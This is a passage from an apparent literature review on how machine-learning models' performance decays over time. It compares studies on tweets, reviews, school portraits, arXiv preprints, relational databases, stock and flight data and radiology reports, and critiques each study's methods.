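Agarwal and Nenkova argue that a single fixed test period shows only how much newer training data helps, not whether a model gets worse. Luu and colleagues chose fixed test periods because following one model through time mixes decay with changes in the difficulty of the text. Both objections are sound, and the two kinds of test give different results in the first table. On the framing task, the old model's score fell by only one point, but it was seven points behind a new model by the end. Its score on summaries fell by more than seven points but ended only three points behind the new model's, so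 the later articles were mostly harder to summarise.

The improvement on names in tweets has a similar explanation. The RoBERTa model trained on 2014 tweets scored between 67 and 70 on each year from 2015 to 2018, then 78 on 2019. Scores for models trained on the other years rose by about as much, so the 2019 tweets must have been easier. On those tweets, the 2014 model scored 2.2 points lower than the one trained on 2018. Luu and colleagues took their name task from the same collection of tweets and found a gap of 5.7 points over five years. In both studies, older training data lowered scores on this task, though not by much.

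Newer training data also helped with reviews. A RoBERTa model trained on reviews from 2001 to 2003 scored higher on reviews from 2016 to 2018 than on reviews from 2004 to 2006, but a model trained on reviews from 2013 to 2015 beat it by five points on the 2016 to 2018 reviews. Tracking only the old model's score would not have revealed this benefit of retraining.

Agarwal and Nenkova had only 2,000 tweets per year, too few to set some aside, so they never tested a model on data from its own training period. They therefore could not have seen a drop in performance between that period and the next.

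### What pretraining changes

The network without pretraining lost more than half its score on names. Its decline over all starting periods was significant on every task except reviews. A network trained only on old tweets has no examples of the names of people who became famous later, whereas a pretrained model's earlier training data may include them.

RoBERTa's pretraining text ran to about 2019 and so overlapped with the test years, which could have made the model look more stable than it would be on future text. Agarwal and Nenkova doubt that this explains their results, because RoBERTa got worse on newspaper sections despite the overlap. Also, a model that used GloVe, a set of word representations released in 2014, did not decline significantly on tweets from 2015 to 2019. However, Agarwal and Nenkova did not vary the age of the pretraining text. Longpre and colleagues did, and found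 that the resulting loss in performance was greater in larger models. Agarwal and Nenkova, who varied the age of the labelled data instead, generally found less decay in larger models.

A better model can improve performance more than newer labels. On the 2019 tweets, replacing the 2014 labels with 2018 labels raised the GloVe model's F1 from 54.1 to 63.0. Keeping the 2014 labels and switching to RoBERTa raised F1 to 77.8.

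Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023) repeated two of Luu and colleagues' tasks with T5, another family of language models, in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*. Performance again fell roughly linearly as the gap between training and test years grew. On the political party task, their largest models averaged a macro-F1 of 83 when the training and test years matched, while models trained on the first or last year of the data averaged 69 or 70 on the years in between.

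Nylund and colleagues trained 58 small models, each on one month of news from 2012 to 2016, and tested every model on every month. Each model predicted text best in its own month, but also did relatively well on the same month in other years. Decay can therefore look worse six months after training than twelve months after.

### School portraits, reviews and preprints

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a widely used benchmark, contains six tasks from five datasets, including school portraits, satellite images, news headlines and hospital records. Performance was on average 20% lower on later data than on held-out data from the training period, and none of the 13 training methods compared closed the gap. This average can't show how common decay is, because a dataset was included only if performance on it dropped substantially and gradually. The average also includes any drop that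 occurred because the later data was harder. In the school portraits that Iovine and colleagues analysed, harder images accounted for more than half of the drop.

Holzinger and Colletti asked whether some kinds of neural network age better than others. They trained about 20 models on each of three datasets:

- Portraits of American high-school students from 1905 to 2013, where the model predicts the student's sex.
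- Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, where it predicts the star rating from the text.
- Titles and abstracts of arXiv preprints from 2000 to 2025, where it assigns papers to seven subjects.

The table shows how much worse the models in each family did on later periods than on the last period of their training data. The loss is in percentage points of accuracy for portraits and points of ROC-AUC for preprints. For reviews, it is the increase in squared error, measured in stars and averaged with equal weight on each of the five ratings.

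| Model family | Portraits | Reviews | Preprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple networks | 7.1–12.7 | 0.075–0.089 | 2.7–3.4 |
| Convolutional networks | 12.3–13.9 | 0.078–0.114 | 2.7–3.4 |
| Residual networks | 12.3–13.9 | | |
| Recurrent networks | | 0.106–0.128 | 2.9–3.2 |
| Transformers | 8.0–10.1 | 0.090–0.094 | 2.8–3.1 |
| Pretrained models with only a final layer trained | 7.9–10.4 | 0.043–0.099 | 2.5–7.3 |

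Convolutional networks detect small patterns among neighbouring pixels anywhere in an image. The large convolutional network's accuracy fell from about 93% on portraits from the end of its training period to 79% on later ones. The accuracy of the smallest simple network, which has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, fell from 69% to 62%.

Holzinger and Colletti propose that the most useful features within a period are often the most specific to it. A network that finds such features is more accurate at first, then loses more accuracy when hairstyles, clothing and image quality change. Maps of the pixels that most affected the output are consistent with this explanation. A convolutional network trained on portraits up to 1970 relied mainly on the area around the eyes, while a simple network used the whole image, including the background. On reviews, recurrent networks,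 which read words in order, had some of the lowest errors at first and the largest increases. On preprints, no family of models had much of an advantage, and most declined by about the same amount. The text models all started from word representations that RoBERTa had learned, and Holzinger and Colletti suggest that these already captured a paper's topic.

Another, simpler explanation for the portrait results is that networks with higher initial accuracy had more to lose. Loss follows initial accuracy at least as closely as it follows the type of network. The small simple network began only 19 points above the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. It lost 37% of that advantage, while the large convolutional network lost 32% of its own. The medium and large simple networks, which began at about 85%, lost 12 to 13 points, as much as the smallest convolutional network. Holzinger and Colletti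 acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of architecture from that of size. They also ran no significance tests and averaged only five training runs for portraits and three for text.

The ranking of model families also depends on when the training data ends. Among models trained on portraits up to 1944, the pretrained ones lost 21 points on average and the convolutional ones 17, the reverse of the overall order. With training data up to 1978, every family did better on later portraits than on those from 1978, so a researcher who used only that split would have concluded that performance improves over time.

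A model that decays faster can still be the best choice. The large convolutional network was still the most accurate of the 21 models on later portraits. The small transformer's error on reviews rose from 0.69 to 0.78 but was still the lowest of any model on later reviews. The ranking did change among models trained only on the first half of 2014, with recurrent networks ending up with larger errors than simple ones. A model's stability also depends on the task. DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained language model, had the smallest performance loss on reviews and the second-largest on preprints.

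Performance falls 14 points on portraits and 3 on preprints, and much of that difference arises because the portrait records cover a longer period. The average gap between the end of training and the test is about 35 years for portraits and 9 for preprints, so both lose 0.3 to 0.4 points a year. This comparison is rough because accuracy and ROC-AUC are different scales.

Decay also depends on how the task is defined. Holzinger and Colletti note that performance fell by roughly 20% on the preprint task in *Wild-Time*, which involves predicting one of 172 categories from the title alone. Their own task has seven broad subjects, includes the abstract as input, and uses a score that label drift barely affects.

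### Database records

Most business data sits in tables, but many of the datasets used to compare methods for tabular data lack dates. *TabReD* (2024) identified 53 datasets in existing benchmarks that might contain drift because they were collected over time. Only 15 had the timestamps needed to split them by time. *TabReD* therefore assembled new timestamped datasets from Kaggle competitions and a large technology company, including one for predicting how long a restaurant order will take to cook.

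Peleška and Šír (2026), in *Incremental Evaluation and Training in Relational Deep Learning*, studied 12 tasks from four databases, each made of several linked tables. The databases cover online advertising, Formula 1 racing, a question-and-answer site and clinical trials. For each task, they trained neural networks on all the data up to each of several dates and tested them on the same final periods. Models trained on more recent data generally did better, and Peleška and Šír conclude that most of the tasks contain concept drift.

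The paper's main text and appendix list different exceptions. The main text lists one, predicting a Formula 1 driver's finishing position, and suggests that its small dataset is the reason. The appendix instead lists two others, predicting whether a driver will fail to finish a race and predicting the success of clinical trial sites.

The evidence for decay is weaker than the general trend suggests. Four of the 12 tasks had enough data for only two training dates, which is too few to establish a trend. The later models also had more training data, which could explain much of the improvement on the small tasks. This advantage is limited on the largest tasks, because no model processed more than 256,000 examples in one round of training.

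They also tested for decay more directly. For five regression tasks, they calculated a fixed model's average error twice, once weighting all later periods equally and once giving almost all the weight to the nearest one. If the model had decayed quickly, the second average should have been much lower than the first. For the model trained from scratch, it was 1% to 5% lower on three tasks and higher on the other two, by 1% and 8%. These models showed little sign of rapid decay over the periods tested.

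### Degradation in 91% of cases

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) make the broadest claim about decay. They paired four standard methods with 32 datasets and found degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs. The datasets covered weather in Basel, patient delays at four hospital facilities, flight delays at 15 airports and the prices of 11 stocks.

The researchers simulated 20,000 deployments, choosing the date and the model's age at random each time. Using many starting dates is a strength of the design. They trained each model on one year of data, then divided its squared error at the later date by its squared error just after training. They excluded datasets with abrupt changes and models that predicted poorly at the start.

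The 91% is the share of pairs that got worse and doesn't measure how much they worsened. In some of the paper's examples, the error hardly changed for several years, while in others it stayed low for a year and then rose sharply. The pairs are also far from independent, because 26 of the 32 datasets come from airports and stocks, and one storm or market crash can affect many of them at once.

The error ratio can also rise when a model has not degraded, because older models are, on average, tested on later dates, when prices may be higher. If a stock's price doubles and the model is always wrong by 1%, its squared error in dollars quadruples. Rescaling the prices, or comparing each old model with a new one on the same dates, would remove this effect.

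Vela and colleagues found that a neural network began to degrade after a year while a linear model trained on the same data remained accurate. This is their main reason for concluding that ageing is a separate phenomenon that drift can trigger but not fully explain. The finding is better evidence that models differ in how well they tolerate the same drift, because neither model's expected error could change if the joint distribution of inputs and labels stayed the same. A linear model, for example, can sometimes follow a quantity that rises above its old range, but a random forest can't, because it predicts averages of values from its training data.

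### A clinical example

Scores can vary widely over time without declining steadily. *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures* (2026) trained models to detect neck fractures in radiology reports from 2017 and tested them on reports from 2018 to 2022. Patients' ages, the share with fractures, the length and vocabulary of the reports, and the scanner software had all changed.

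With standard fine-tuning, Gemma-3-4B had an average F1 of 0.871 over 90-day windows, with a standard deviation of 0.062. The smaller Gemma-3-1B averaged 0.615, with a standard deviation of 0.100. Training that also used the radiologist's summary raised the averages to 0.893 and 0.750 and reduced the variation. Performance fluctuated between windows, but an average and a standard deviation can't show whether it fell as the reports got newer. F1 also depends on how common fractures are, and a 90-day window may contain few of them.

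### What the tasks that decay have in common

The clearest comparisons test different tasks on data from the same source. On Twitter, old training data hurts performance much more when the model predicts a politician's party than when it predicts whether a name belongs to a person, a place or an organisation. In the *New York Times*, RoBERTa models trained on the oldest articles ended up 8.4 points behind those trained on newer articles at choosing an article's section, but only 1.2 points behind at restoring capital letters.

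The text tasks with the largest performance losses involve predicting who wrote or published something, or which section an editor filed it under. The answers depend on circumstances outside the text, such as which party is in power, which stories a publisher is covering and how a newspaper divides its sections. A model trained on data from 2015 can learn to associate certain topics with one party, and that association can disappear after an election. Predicting whether a reviewer enjoyed a meal depends more on the ordinary meanings of words, which change slowly.

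The evidence for this pattern comes from about a dozen text tasks, and there are exceptions. Old training data lowered scores by 15 points on classifying scientific terms by type, a task that would seem to depend on meaning, although this drop occurred over more than two decades. Luu and colleagues did not try to separate changes in language from changes in the relationship between text and label. That would require comparing the labels of similar texts from different periods, as Cai and colleagues did for satellite images.
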